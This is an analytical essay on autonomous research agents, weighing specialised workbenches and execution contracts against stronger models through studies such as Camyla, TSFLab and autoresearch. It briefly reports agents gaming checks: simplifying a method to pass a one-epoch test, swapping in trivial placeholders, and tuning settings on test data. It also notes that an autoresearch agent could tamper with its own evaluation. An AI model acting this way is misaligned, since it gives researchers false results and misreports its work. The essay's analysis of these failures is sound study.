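# Do specialised workbenches and narrow agent interfaces matter more than model capability for reliable autonomous research?

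## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Autonomous research agents are AI systems that carry out a research project with little or no human help. A language model picks an idea, writes the code for an experiment, runs it, reads the outcome and tries again. In the more ambitious systems, it also writes the paper. Such systems have existed since 2024 and now work in fields from machine learning to drug discovery, but they still fail often. Some runs crash or stop partway, and others finish but return an invalid result, for example because the agent used the test data to choose its settings.

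One proposed remedy is to improve the infrastructure around the model, so that the agent works with tools built for its field and runs every experiment the same way. The other is to use a stronger model, which its proponents expect to bring larger gains and eventually make the infrastructure unnecessary.

*Camyla* (Gao, Li and colleagues, April 2026) describes a research system for medical image segmentation, which means marking out organs or lesions in a scan pixel by pixel. The system completed every project in its test, while six general-purpose research agents completed 46% to 69%. Gao, Li and colleagues conclude from this difference that, "in this setting", "infrastructure quality, not model capability, appears to be the primary bottleneck". They recommend investing in workbenches built for one field, which "may yield greater returns than relying on more capable foundation models alone".

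Gao and colleagues call this claim a design hypothesis and limit it to fields with well-defined experimental workflows. They tested it only in segmentation, which fits that description well because it has standard scores, strong published baselines and an established training pipeline. They say it remains open whether the claim carries over to reinforcement learning or materials science. The word "alone" limits the comparison to a model with a workbench against a better model without one, so the claim doesn't imply that models are unimportant. Elsewhere in the same discussion, though, they go further and call field-specific infrastructure a "prerequisite" for reliable autonomous research. Calling infrastructure a bottleneck, a better investment or a prerequisite makes three different claims, and each needs different evidence.

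### Models, harnesses and workbenches

A *model* here is the trained language model that produces an agent's text, code and decisions. The *harness*, which some people call a scaffold, is the software that makes an agent out of it: the prompts, tools, memory, error handling, and the loop that calls the model again after each step. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write an *agent* as the pair of a model and a harness. They give the harness six jobs, which are presenting observations, managing context, running the control loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and verifying results. A score on a long task therefore never belongs to the model by itself. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering post from the company behind the Claude models, makes the same point about testing: whoever evaluates an agent evaluates the harness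 and the model together. (Anthropic also uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that sets tasks and grades answers, which is a different thing.)

A *workbench* is separate from the agent and supplies it with knowledge, procedures and experimental tools. *TSFLAB* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for time series forecasting, the prediction of quantities such as electricity demand from their past values. In its notation, an agent π consists of a model and a harness. Adding a workbench W gives an augmented agent π* = Augment(π, W) with the same model and harness. One way to tell a harness from a workbench is to replace one coding agent, such as Claude Code, with another, such as Codex. The harness changes, but the new agent can use the same workbench. Shen and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, because support for a field that is built into a harness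 serves only one agent and has to be rebuilt for the next.

Studies in this debate vary different parts of the arrangement:

- Shen and colleagues keep the agent fixed and change the workbench, then keep the workbench and change the agent.
- Gao and colleagues compare whole systems. Camyla has a workbench, CamylaNet, but also its own search procedure, memory and feedback, which belong to its harness. The rival agents received the CamylaNet documentation too, so this isn't a comparison of workbench against no workbench.
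- *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) keeps the model fixed and changes the harness.
- Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, vary both model and harness, as do *MedicalHarness* (2026) and *Finding the Right Fit* (2026).
- *DeltaScience* (2026) takes its evidence from the logs of failed runs on scientific problems.

Much of the controlled evidence therefore comes from tests of harnesses, often on coding tasks. It applies to workbenches only to the extent that software inside the agent and software outside it have similar effects. That seems plausible for improvements such as clearer error messages, but less so for changes to memory or the control loop, which a workbench doesn't change.

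### Interfaces, contracts and feedback

The *agent interface* is the set of commands, functions and files through which an agent acts, together with the form in which results come back. The *action space* is everything the agent can do, and it is narrow when only a few kinds of action are possible. CamylaNet has a narrow interface. One function prepares a dataset, one trains a network and one evaluates it. To try a new idea, the agent overrides a single method that returns the network, and it can write any network within that method. Data loading, the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) and the learning-rate schedule are already supplied. Gao and colleagues list new loss functions among the research ideas that the agent effectively cannot pursue through this interface.

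An *execution contract* is a set of fixed rules for running and scoring an experiment, so that two runs are comparable and other people can repeat them. As an example of what can happen without one, Shen and colleagues report that the official code for Informer, a forecasting model, mistakenly dropped the last batch of test data during evaluation, which influenced the settings of many later studies. In TSFLab, the agent declares an experiment and a shared runner executes it. The runner checks the configuration before training starts, fits the data scaling on training data only, uses validation data to select the trained version, and computes the metrics the same way every time.

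*Structured feedback* means that results and errors come back in a set form that distinguishes different kinds of failure. Camyla's memory records whether a method crashed because of a fixable bug or ran correctly but failed to beat the baseline. Training logs can't show when the agent has replaced a difficult component with a trivial placeholder, so that the proposed method never ran. Camyla checks for this with a separate audit that compares the code with the proposal.

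Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, offers an example small enough to describe almost in full. Karpathy, an AI researcher, set up a repository in which an agent tries overnight to improve the training of a small language model. Three files matter:

- `train.py` holds the network, the optimizer and the training loop. This is the only file the agent edits, and everything in it is open to change.
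- `prepare.py` holds the data preparation, the fixed constants and the evaluation code. It stays as it is.
- `program.md` holds the agent's instructions, which the human edits.

Every training run lasts five minutes of wall-clock time, excluding startup and compilation, so the agent can run about twelve experiments an hour. The only score is validation bits per byte, and lower is better. It is the model's total prediction error (cross-entropy) on held-out text, divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits and then by the number of bytes in the text. Dividing by bytes keeps the comparison fair if the agent changes the model's vocabulary. The agent keeps a change if the score improves and restores the previous version if it gets worse. If a run crashes, the agent tries a few fixes and drops the idea if they fail.

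The fixed time limit makes runs comparable whatever the agent changes but, as Karpathy notes, only on the same hardware. Autoresearch is very small, but it counts as a workbench under Shen and colleagues' distinction because any coding agent, such as Claude or Codex, can use it.

It is less clear how narrow its action space is. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a reader's notes on the code, points out that nothing technical prevents the agent from removing the time limit, which `train.py` itself applies, or from tampering with the evaluation function. These restrictions hold because the agent follows its instructions. Even this minimal infrastructure thus relies on the model's obedience, and a weaker or less obedient model might get less out of the same three files.

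### Measuring reliability

The simplest measure of reliability is the *completion rate*, the share of assigned research tasks that end in a valid result. Studies define "valid" differently, so their completion rates are not directly comparable. Gao and colleagues count a task as completed when the experiment executes successfully, and they count separately how often the result beats the baseline. Shen and colleagues are stricter. They count a reproduction of a published paper only if its results pass a review, and a benchmark result only if the agent implemented the right method faithfully and followed the evaluation protocol. In *DeltaScience*, 68.4% of the runs that scored zero had executed to the end and then failed the scientific checks. A definition based on execution might have counted many of them as completed.

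Agents also give different results on different attempts at the same task, and two further measures deal with this. *pass@k* is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k attempts. *pass^k*, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for customer-service agents, is the share that it solves in all k. If an agent attempts each task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are:

- pass@k = 1 − the average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
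- pass^k = the average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction in the second line is the share of possible sets of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded.

Suppose two systems work on ten tasks. System A always solves the same five and never solves the others, while System B has an even chance on every attempt at every task. Both succeed in half of their attempts on average, but their scores over five attempts per task differ. A scores 50% on both pass@5 and pass^5, while B scores about 97% on pass@5 and about 3% on pass^5. The average completion rate alone therefore doesn't determine pass^k. If an agent tries four tasks three times each and completes 8 of the 12 attempts, its pass^3 could be anything from 0% to 50%.

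Real models show the same gap. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, with 20 attempts at each. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, succeeded in 51.70% of attempts. It solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once but only 10.93% every time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of attempts and solved 47.53% of the tasks every time, so the two models differ much more in consistency than in average success. If all tasks were equally hard for Qwen, it would succeed on all 20 attempts for only about two tasks in a million. The 10.93% therefore suggests that it can do some tasks reliably and others only occasionally.

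The right measure for research depends on how easy it is to recognise a good result. In autoresearch, a failed idea takes five minutes and the score exposes it, so one success in many attempts is useful. Where nobody can easily check the outcome, a high pass@k is of little use because the user can't tell which attempt succeeded. An execution contract with a trustworthy score can therefore make an unreliable agent useful without making it more consistent.

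### Four meanings of "matters more"

People who agree on all these terms could still disagree about whether infrastructure matters more than the model, because "matters more" has at least four meanings.

The claim may mean that the next improvement in infrastructure would help more than the next improvement in the model, which is the natural reading of "bottleneck". Testing this takes at least four measurements, covering a weaker and a stronger model, each with and without the workbench. Suppose the weaker model completes 50% of tasks without the workbench and 95% with it, and the stronger model completes 80% and 97%. Starting from the weaker model without the workbench, adding the workbench gains 45 points and switching to the stronger model gains 30. Once the workbench is in place, switching models gains only 2 points. The answer therefore depends on the starting point. It also depends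 on which model upgrade is compared with which workbench, because there is no common unit for the size of the two changes.

The claim could also mean that the harness accounts for more of the variation in scores than the model does. Zhang and colleagues defend a version of this claim, limited to long tasks and frontier models of comparable capability. They divide the variance of benchmark scores into a part due to the model, a part due to the harness, and an *interaction*, which depends on which model is paired with which harness. Testing the claim requires a crossed design, in which every model runs under every harness, and repeated runs to separate out chance differences, as *MedicalHarness* does with a fourth component. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?*, studies that swap whole harnesses have typically run each combination only once or twice.

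The result can depend on how one treats the interaction. Zhang and colleagues claim that the harness part and the interaction together are larger than the model part. However, their test for refuting this claim compares the average variance across models under a fixed harness with the average variance across harnesses under a fixed model. *MedicalHarness* includes a proof that, when every combination of model and harness has the same number of runs, the interaction adds equally to both averages, so the outcome depends only on the separate model and harness parts. If the model part is 5, the harness part is 3 and the interaction is 4, the claim is true because 3 + 4 is greater than 5, but the test refutes it because 5 + 4 is greater than 3 + 4. It seems more sensible to report the interaction separately, without crediting it to either the model or the harness.

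The shares also depend on which models and harnesses are compared. Similar models will account for little of the variation. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites results from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, where scores span 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model and 16.8 points across twelve models with one harness.

Gao and colleagues use the word "prerequisite", which suggests a third meaning, that reliable research is impossible without the infrastructure. An ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes, can support this claim, but testing a single model isn't enough. Systems without the infrastructure would have to fail even with the strongest models available, and one agent that works reliably without a workbench would refute the claim for its field. The claim also needs a threshold for "reliably", since some general-purpose agents completed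 more than half of the Camyla tasks. Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't show that infrastructure matters more than model capability, because a capable enough model is also a prerequisite.

Finally, infrastructure may matter more per dollar. *Finding the Right Fit* compared 66 combinations of model and harness and found that the same model can cost several times more under one harness than under another, and that spending more doesn't reliably raise the score. The measure to compare is the cost per valid result, including failed attempts. Shen and colleagues count tokens and time this way. They estimate that the larger model GPT-6 Sol cost about 18 times as much as GPT-6 Luna on reproduction tasks where both completed every attempt with TSFLab, excluding the cost of re-reading cached text.

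Such figures leave out the resources needed to build the workbench. Adding one forecasting method to TSFLab took 6.1 million tokens on average, including cached text, and the workbench holds 323 methods. A full comparison would spread those tokens over all the tasks that later use the methods. It would also have to count upkeep. The maintainers of TSLib, an older library of forecasting models, announced in April 2026 that they no longer had the capacity to maintain it.

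## Theoretical arguments for each side

The theoretical case for infrastructure rests on how errors build up over a long task and on an analogy with control theory. The case for stronger models comes mostly from the history of AI research.

### Compounding errors

Suppose a research project takes N steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the project. The chance of success is then p^N. An agent that gets 97% of its steps right completes a thirty-step project 40% of the time. If a workbench takes over twenty of those steps, such as loading the data and computing the scores, leaving the agent ten, the success rate rises to 74%. A model that gets 99% of its steps right also succeeds 74% of the time without the workbench, and 90% with it.

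| Success per step | 30 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 40% | 74% |
| 99% | 74% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 99% |

If a task has N steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the logarithm of the overall success rate is N × ln p. Cutting the number of steps to a third therefore has almost the same effect as cutting the error rate per step to a third. The formula gives no general reason to prefer either side, so the better choice is whichever cut takes fewer resources.

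Workbenches remain useful for stronger models if people give those models longer projects. In the bottom row, at 99.9% success per step, the workbench adds only 2 points, so someone might expect strong models to make workbenches unnecessary, but this assumes that projects stay the same length. A 300-step project at 99.9% per step succeeds 74% of the time, and a workbench that cuts it to 100 steps raises this to 90%.

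*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula to argue for better models. Without self-correction, a model with per-step accuracy p reaches a success rate s on tasks of up to ln s / ln p steps. For a 50% success rate, that is about 23 steps at 97% accuracy, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the feasible task about ten times longer, even though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps.

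The calculation also assumes that the workbench never fails at the twenty steps it takes over. Tested code is probably more reliable than an agent at repetitive work, but a bug in it is repeated in every run, as happened with Informer's evaluation code.

The best-known version of the argument measures tasks by how long a human would need to do them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same risk of failure in every minute of a task. The agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. In 2026, Ord concluded instead that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

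Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that average curves of success against task length can't establish how risk changes within a task. If every task has a constant risk of failure but some tasks are riskier than others, the average curve looks as though the risk falls over time. The same curve is even compatible with a risk that rises within each task. We therefore can't use it to estimate how much a workbench would help by making a task shorter.

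### When errors are correlated, recoverable or silent

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, points out that real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found them doing better in *APIFlow-Bench*, which ran 19 models under one harness on short software tasks and on chains of up to twenty of these tasks. Excluding two families of chains that almost no run passed, the models succeeded on 74% of the twenty-task chains, compared with the 41% expected if errors were independent. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which doesn't check every earlier task in a chain. Wan and colleagues think the rest arises because a model that handles the early parts of an environment tends to handle the later parts too.

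Of 219 failed runs on these chains, 169 did the work correctly and failed only on the final answer. Two of the nine environments accounted for 167 of those 169.

If an agent's errors are correlated, shortening a project can have no benefit. In the extreme case, an agent gets 97% of its steps right because it completes 97% of projects perfectly and fails at every step of the others. Its success rate is then 97% whatever the project's length, so removing twenty steps doesn't improve it. If failures cluster at one difficult step, a workbench helps by taking over that step, and removing other steps hardly matters.

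Errors can also cause further errors, which makes long tasks harder than the formula implies. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the coding agent SWE-agent, where GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference. Zhao provides more controlled evidence that length itself matters. In four experiments, a model asked for twice as many steps was less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop, so a workbench that gives the model less to read might raise its accuracy per step as well as reduce the number of steps.

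Many errors don't ruin a project, because the agent can repair them. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, while a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently and a chance r of recovering. If r is zero, a thirty-step run ends clean 40% of the time, as in the simple formula. If r is 25%, it ends clean about 80% of the time, a larger gain than either the workbench or the better model gave above. The numbers are only illustrative, but what lets an agent recover seems to matter a great deal to this debate.

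An agent can only deliberately repair an error that it notices. A crash is obvious, but an experiment that accidentally trains on the test data looks like a success because it returns a better score. Agents may also ignore visible evidence of an error. Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that in 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and the agents mostly ignored it. They studied only failed runs, so we can't tell from their sample how often agents catch their errors in time.

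Silent errors seem to be the strongest argument for an execution contract. A runner that always fits the data scaling only on training data prevents one such error, and a configuration check turns others into visible failures. Both measures work only for errors the builders anticipated.

### The harness as a controller

Zhang and colleagues argue that the harness should handle recovery. They describe an agent as a feedback loop, like a thermostat and a heater. The state s_t is everything in the agent's context window and memory at step t. The harness selects part of it, c(s_t), to show to the model. The model is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, and it produces an action a_t. The environment returns an observation o_t, and the harness, as the *controller*, combines the state, action and observation into the next state.

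In this picture the model sees only what the harness shows it and remembers only what the harness passes on. Zhang and colleagues name three quantities that determine reliability over a long task:

- *Stability* means that the agent doesn't move away from its goal on average. If V(s_t) is the distance from the current state to the nearest states consistent with the goal, a run is stable when E[V(s_{t+1}) | s_t] ≤ V(s_t) at every step.
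- *Context drift* is how far the content of the context window has moved from where it started. Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(p_t ‖ p_0), a measure of the difference between two distributions, here of numerical representations of the context at step t and at the start.
- *Control lag* is the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem and a corrective signal reaching the model. During that time the agent continues to act on a corrupted state.

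They regard all three as properties of the harness. They argue that a stronger model makes fewer errors, but that the response to an error "does not improve when the model is upgraded". This premise is their structural reason for the Binding Constraint Thesis, the claim that the harness often accounts for more of the variation in scores than the model does. Their experiment with three models and three harnesses measures the variation in scores but not the three quantities.

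The premise does not follow from the definitions. Stability depends on the expected next state, which is averaged over the actions the model might choose, so a model that chooses better actions makes the same harness more stable. The model also affects context drift, because its outputs enter the context. Drift is also an odd measure of failure, since an agent that learns something useful moves away from its initial context too. Control lag belongs mainly to the harness, but it is measured only until the signal reaches the model, so it does not count the model's response or errors that the harness never detects.

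### Does recovery improve with the model?

A direct test is to give different models the same error under the same harness. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) did this with errors that agents had made in customer-service and other software tasks, restoring the environment to the moment after each error and letting 12 models continue. Without help, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 21% of the errors it faced, while the other models corrected between 0% and 3%. Some of the errors could not be fixed, so a perfect score was impossible. The ten open-weight models also faced an extra set of tasks, but on the telecom and banking tasks that all 12 attempted, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 24% of the errors and the other eleven corrected none.

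*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) reports a similar difference between two generations of one model family. In computer-use tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. The gap was about as large on tasks where both models made errors. This comparison is less controlled because each model faced its own errors, and some errors are easier to repair than others.

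The premise is therefore false as stated, but the harness still matters for recovery from errors. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) changed only how the harness delivered an error message. On tasks with explicit errors, the change raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32–70 billion. It brought no measurable gain on a set of tasks that included silent corruption.

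A harness can also make recovery impossible. In an experiment with induced hardware faults, *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents never recovered after the model repeated a single token until it hit its output limit. The test harness treated such a turn as no progress and ended the run.

Dokme and colleagues also varied the help that each model received. Telling most models that something had gone wrong, or even where, made almost no difference. A repair plan raised GPT-6.1-sol's correction rate from 21% to 43% and the average across all models from 2% to 11%. On the telecom and banking tasks, GPT-6.1-sol improved with every additional piece of information, while the other eleven models corrected nothing until they received the plan. A workbench can often show an agent where an error is, but it will rarely have a tested repair plan. Structured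 feedback may therefore help stronger models more, although the compounding formula suggests the opposite for removing steps.

A weaker version of the premise holds. The harness limits which errors an agent can recover from, because it controls what the model sees and whether the run continues. Model capability matters within that limit. The limit is a good reason to build better feedback, but it doesn't show that the harness matters more than the model.

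### The Bitter Lesson

The opposing case starts from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay in which the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton argues that general methods that make use of computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, researchers had tried to encode how people understand the game, but massive search defeated the world champion in 1997. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later with search and self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and computer vision went through a similar change.

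Sutton concludes that building human knowledge into a method always helps in the short term, but that progress then plateaus and the added structure may even hold it back. This is partly because computation keeps getting cheaper, and human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less able to use the extra computation.

Martin (2025) applies this to agents in an account of building a research assistant, and quotes advice from Hyung Won Chung of OpenAI to add the structure that current models need and remove it later, because it will "bottleneck further improvement". *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) goes further, predicting that the next generation of models will absorb almost all harness code. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, argues that models are already absorbing it into their weights.

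Gregor Zunic, a co-founder of Browser Use, a company that builds agents for operating web browsers, argues in *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses* (April 2026) that every helper function, such as one for clicking a button, is a constraint the model has to work around. The company had written separate programs to catch ten ways a browser tab can crash. It replaced its framework with about 600 lines of code, direct access to Chrome's low-level control protocol, and permission for the agent to edit its own helper functions. According to Zunic, when a tab crashes, the agent now reads the error, reconnects and tries again by itself. When the developers forgot to include a function for uploading files, the agent wrote one in the middle of a task.

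If this is right, the model can handle recovery instead of the harness, which Zhang and colleagues say can't happen. But the evidence is a company's account of its own product, with anecdotes and no completion rates. The argument also relies on the model having seen a great deal of text about Chrome in training, and it seems less likely to have seen as much about a laboratory's own data formats or instruments.

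One reply, from Zhang and colleagues, is that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, and that the developers of Claude Code redesigned components instead of removing them. But developers' choices don't show whether the models need those components. Testing whether the gains from a harness shrink as models improve requires running several generations of models with and without the same harness.

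A harness also doesn't have to be hand-built. The post *Meta-Harness* describes a system of the same name, in which a general coding agent reads the records of earlier runs, finds where they failed and writes a better harness. The resulting harnesses beat the best hand-built ones in text classification, mathematical reasoning and coding. On this view, the Bitter Lesson is mainly an argument against designing structure by hand, rather than against using structure at all.

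The most important reply for research agents is that a fixed way of scoring experiments is part of the environment and doesn't prescribe how the agent should think. In Go, one of Sutton's own examples, a program that learns by self-play discovers its own strategy, but people supply the rules and the definition of winning. Raykar (2025) comes close to this position, expecting models to keep improving on tasks with clear, verifiable goals and recommending that developers leave the method to the agent. *Meta-Harness* also needs such a score to compare harnesses during its search.

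This reply applies to only part of a workbench. Separate test data and a standard metric define the task, whereas CamylaNet's supplied loss function and TSFLab's library of forecasting methods contain human ideas about how to solve it. The distinction isn't always clear. Autoresearch's five-minute limit makes runs comparable, but it also favours ideas that improve results within five minutes.

Finally, the two positions may apply to different periods. Sutton grants that built-in knowledge helps at first, so a workbench can be the better investment this year and an obstacle later. Raykar accepts this and advises making hand-built parts easy to remove.

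Both sides cite the same case, in which the software company Vercel cut one of its agents from 15 tools to 2 and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues count this as a gain from the harness, while *The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* lists it as a reason to keep harnesses light. Both readings are reasonable, because the choice of harness mattered and the better harness had fewer tools.

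### Reliability against expressiveness

Narrowing an agent's action space removes ways to fail. Zhang and colleagues looked at coding runs that failed under their minimal harness and succeeded under a more constrained one. The constrained harness had fewer tools and a stricter format for actions, and the agent made smaller changes that were less likely to break working code. That harness also managed context differently, so the successes can't be attributed to the narrower action space alone.

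The number of tools is a poor measure of how narrow an action space is. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 coding agents and found that each had between 0 and 37 tools. Yet every agent that let the model act on its own could read, search, edit and run code. A single command that runs arbitrary code lets an agent do more than dozens of specialised functions would, so Vercel's agent didn't necessarily have less freedom with 2 tools than with 15.

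A narrow interface prevents the agent from expressing some discoveries, such as a new loss function in CamylaNet. How much this matters depends on the model. In the earlier example, a workbench raises a weaker model's completion rate from 50% to 95% and a stronger model's from 80% to 97%. Suppose a share x of the worthwhile ideas doesn't fit the interface, and the agent is equally likely to try any of them. With the workbench, the weaker model completes 95% × (1 − x) of the worthwhile ideas it tries, compared with 50% without it, so the workbench is better as long as x is below 47%. For the stronger model, the limit is 18%.

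This is a version of the Bitter Lesson in which the workbench becomes less useful as the model improves, even if the workbench itself gets no worse. A better model has fewer failures for the workbench to prevent, but the workbench still excludes the same ideas. The calculation treats all ideas as equally valuable, so it may overstate the workbench's value if the most original ideas are the ones it excludes.

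Developers may also narrow an interface too far because failures are easier to see than missed discoveries. *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) recommends changing the harness after every mistake so that the agent never repeats it. Each failed run gives developers a reason to add a restriction, but no log shows the experiments the agent would have tried without it. In *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks*, Zunic prefers instead to start with the largest possible action space and add restrictions afterwards.

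An interface can restrict the scoring and leave the method open, as autoresearch does. Some discoveries require an agent to question its own test, though very few require it to change the test. An agent that could run Informer's evaluation code but not read it would have had little chance of finding the dropped batch. Letting the agent read the scoring code and report problems, but not edit the code, would keep most of the reliability and still allow that kind of discovery.

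## The Camyla study: comparing whole research systems

CamylaNet, the workbench inside Camyla, lets the agent control only the network and keeps the scoring and much else fixed. Gao and colleagues built it on nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program that configures itself for each dataset using rules, for example to choose how large a piece of the image to process at once.

### How CamylaNet runs an experiment

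An experiment consists of three function calls:

1. `plan_and_preprocess` takes a dataset, measures properties of its images, prepares them for training in 2D, 3D or both, and returns a plan that records how it did so.
2. `training_network` takes this plan and a trainer, which contains the network. It runs the training and returns a folder of results and a log.
3. `evaluate` runs the trained network on the evaluation images, scores each case, and writes a summary in a fixed format.

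The calls run in separate processes, so that leftovers from one experiment can't affect the next.

To try a new network, the agent overrides the method `build_network_architecture`. This method receives the number of input channels, the number of classes to mark, and some settings derived from the dataset, and it must return a network that scores every class at every pixel of an image. The trainer around it takes about six lines of code.

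Code from language models often looks correct but fails when it runs, because two layers don't fit together or the GPU runs out of memory. Before full training, Camyla therefore uses a CamylaNet function to train every candidate for a single epoch and then run the validation step. This check avoids a lot of wasted computation, but it also rewards code that merely runs. In one log, Camyla's own diagnostic agent concluded that the coding agent had simplified the proposed method "to pass the 1-epoch test".

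Gao and colleagues also trained a bank of 14 published networks in advance. Some work only in 2D and others only in 3D, so at most nine can be compared on a 2D dataset and at most ten on a 3D one. The best-scoring network on each dataset is the baseline that an agent has to beat. nnU-Net's own network was the best on about half of the datasets.

### The search around the workbench

Camyla's harness selects the experiments that CamylaNet runs. It searches recent papers and writes up to three proposals for new networks per dataset, with about ten trials for each proposal. In each trial, two coding agents independently implement the next change, CamylaNet trains both networks, and the system keeps the one that scores higher. A run on one dataset can produce about 60 networks.

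A search rule chooses which proposal to work on next. It gives each proposal a score:

score = Q + 1.5 × (1 + Q)³ × √N_total / (1 + N)

Q is the average quality of the proposal's trials so far, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 equals the baseline. N is the number of trials the proposal has had, and N_total is the number of trials for all proposals plus the number of proposals. The second term is a bonus for proposals with few trials, and the factor (1 + Q)³ shrinks the bonus for those that have done badly. The factor is 1 at baseline level, about 3.4 at Q = 0.5 and 0 at Q = −1. Camyla scores a crashed trial 0.2 below the nearest working version, so that one bug doesn't rule out a good proposal. Once any trial beats the baseline, Camyla stops using the formula and keeps refining the best network so far.

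With the memory, the coding agents don't have to read raw logs. Camyla summarises each trial in two or three sentences and stores the summary, with the scores, in a history of the current proposal. When work on a proposal ends, the agents working on the next one receive a digest of that history.

After a disappointing trial, a diagnostic agent writes five suggestions of different kinds. They can concern the architecture, numerical settings, bugs, or parts of the proposal that the code omits or simplifies. Each coding agent picks one or two. Gao and colleagues introduced this range of suggestions because a single diagnosis tends to lock an agent into one line of small fixes.

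One round from Camyla's logs shows how its parts work together. The task was to mark the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, in photographs of the retina. The baseline scored 0.714 and Camyla's first new network scored 0.684. The diagnostic agent found that the code lacked a component central to the proposal and reduced the image features to too coarse a grid. One coding agent added the component and used a finer grid, which raised the score to 0.768. The other followed two different suggestions, and its network scored 0.675. Camyla kept the 0.768 network and recorded the other as a failed attempt. Two further proposals, each building on the best network from the one before, scored 0.783 and then 0.819.

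### The trial

The test set, CamylaBench, consists of all 31 medical segmentation datasets with public images and labels that the journal *Scientific Data* published in 2025. They range from brain MRI to dental X-rays and contain between 24 and 10,662 training cases. Gao and colleagues picked five at random for developing the system and kept 26 for the blind test. They used recent datasets so that a language model couldn't rely on memorised solutions. This probably doesn't eliminate the risk, though it reduces it, because models released in 2026 may have been trained on papers from 2025, and the names of two datasets, BONBID2023 and Endoscapes2023, include an earlier year.

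The main score is the *Dice coefficient*, which measures the overlap between the area A that the network marks and the area B that a human expert marked:

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Dice is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If both areas cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them, Dice is 0.8, or 80%. The second score, *HD95*, measures errors at the boundary, so lower is better. It is the 95th percentile of the distances from points on each outline to the nearest point on the other. Using the 95th percentile instead of the maximum keeps a few stray pixels from dominating the score.

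A system beats the baseline if its Dice is more than 0.5 percentage points higher. If the two Dice scores are within 0.5 points, the one with the lower HD95 wins, so a network can win with a slightly lower Dice than the baseline.

Gao and colleagues ran Camyla twice, once with DeepSeek V3.2 generating the ideas and once with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared it with six other set-ups on the 26 blind datasets. Four used the autoresearch design with a general coding agent, and two were versions of AI Scientist, an earlier system that goes from an idea to a finished paper.

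| System | Completed (of 26) | Beat the baseline (of 26) | Wins as a share of completed | Drifted from plan (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camyla, ideas from DeepSeek V3.2 | 26 | 14 | 54% | 0 |
| Camyla, ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 18 | 69% | 0 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 18 | 10 | 56% | 4 |
| Claude Code with GLM 4.7 | 16 | 10 | 63% | 12 |
| Claude Code with MiniMax 2.5 | 15 | 12 | 80% | 14 |
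| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 12 | 8 | 67% | 10 |
| AI Scientist | 18 | 5 | 28% | – |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 12 | 3 | 25% | – |

Camyla's lead is much larger in datasets completed than in datasets where it beat the baseline. Claude Code with MiniMax 2.5 finished only 15 datasets but beat the baseline on 12, close to the 14 for Camyla's DeepSeek run. When the four general coding agents finished a dataset, they beat the baseline about as often as Camyla did. This suggests that Camyla's advantage lies mostly in finishing, but the agents may have finished mainly the easier datasets, so it doesn't prove that their ideas were as good.

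### How solid the wins are

Camyla selects its networks by their Dice on the same evaluation images used to judge whether it has won. The more networks a system tries, the more likely one is to score well by luck. Suppose all networks were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten baselines would on average score 1.5 points above the true level, and the best of 60 new networks would score 2.3 points above it. The difference of 0.8 points would be enough for a win.

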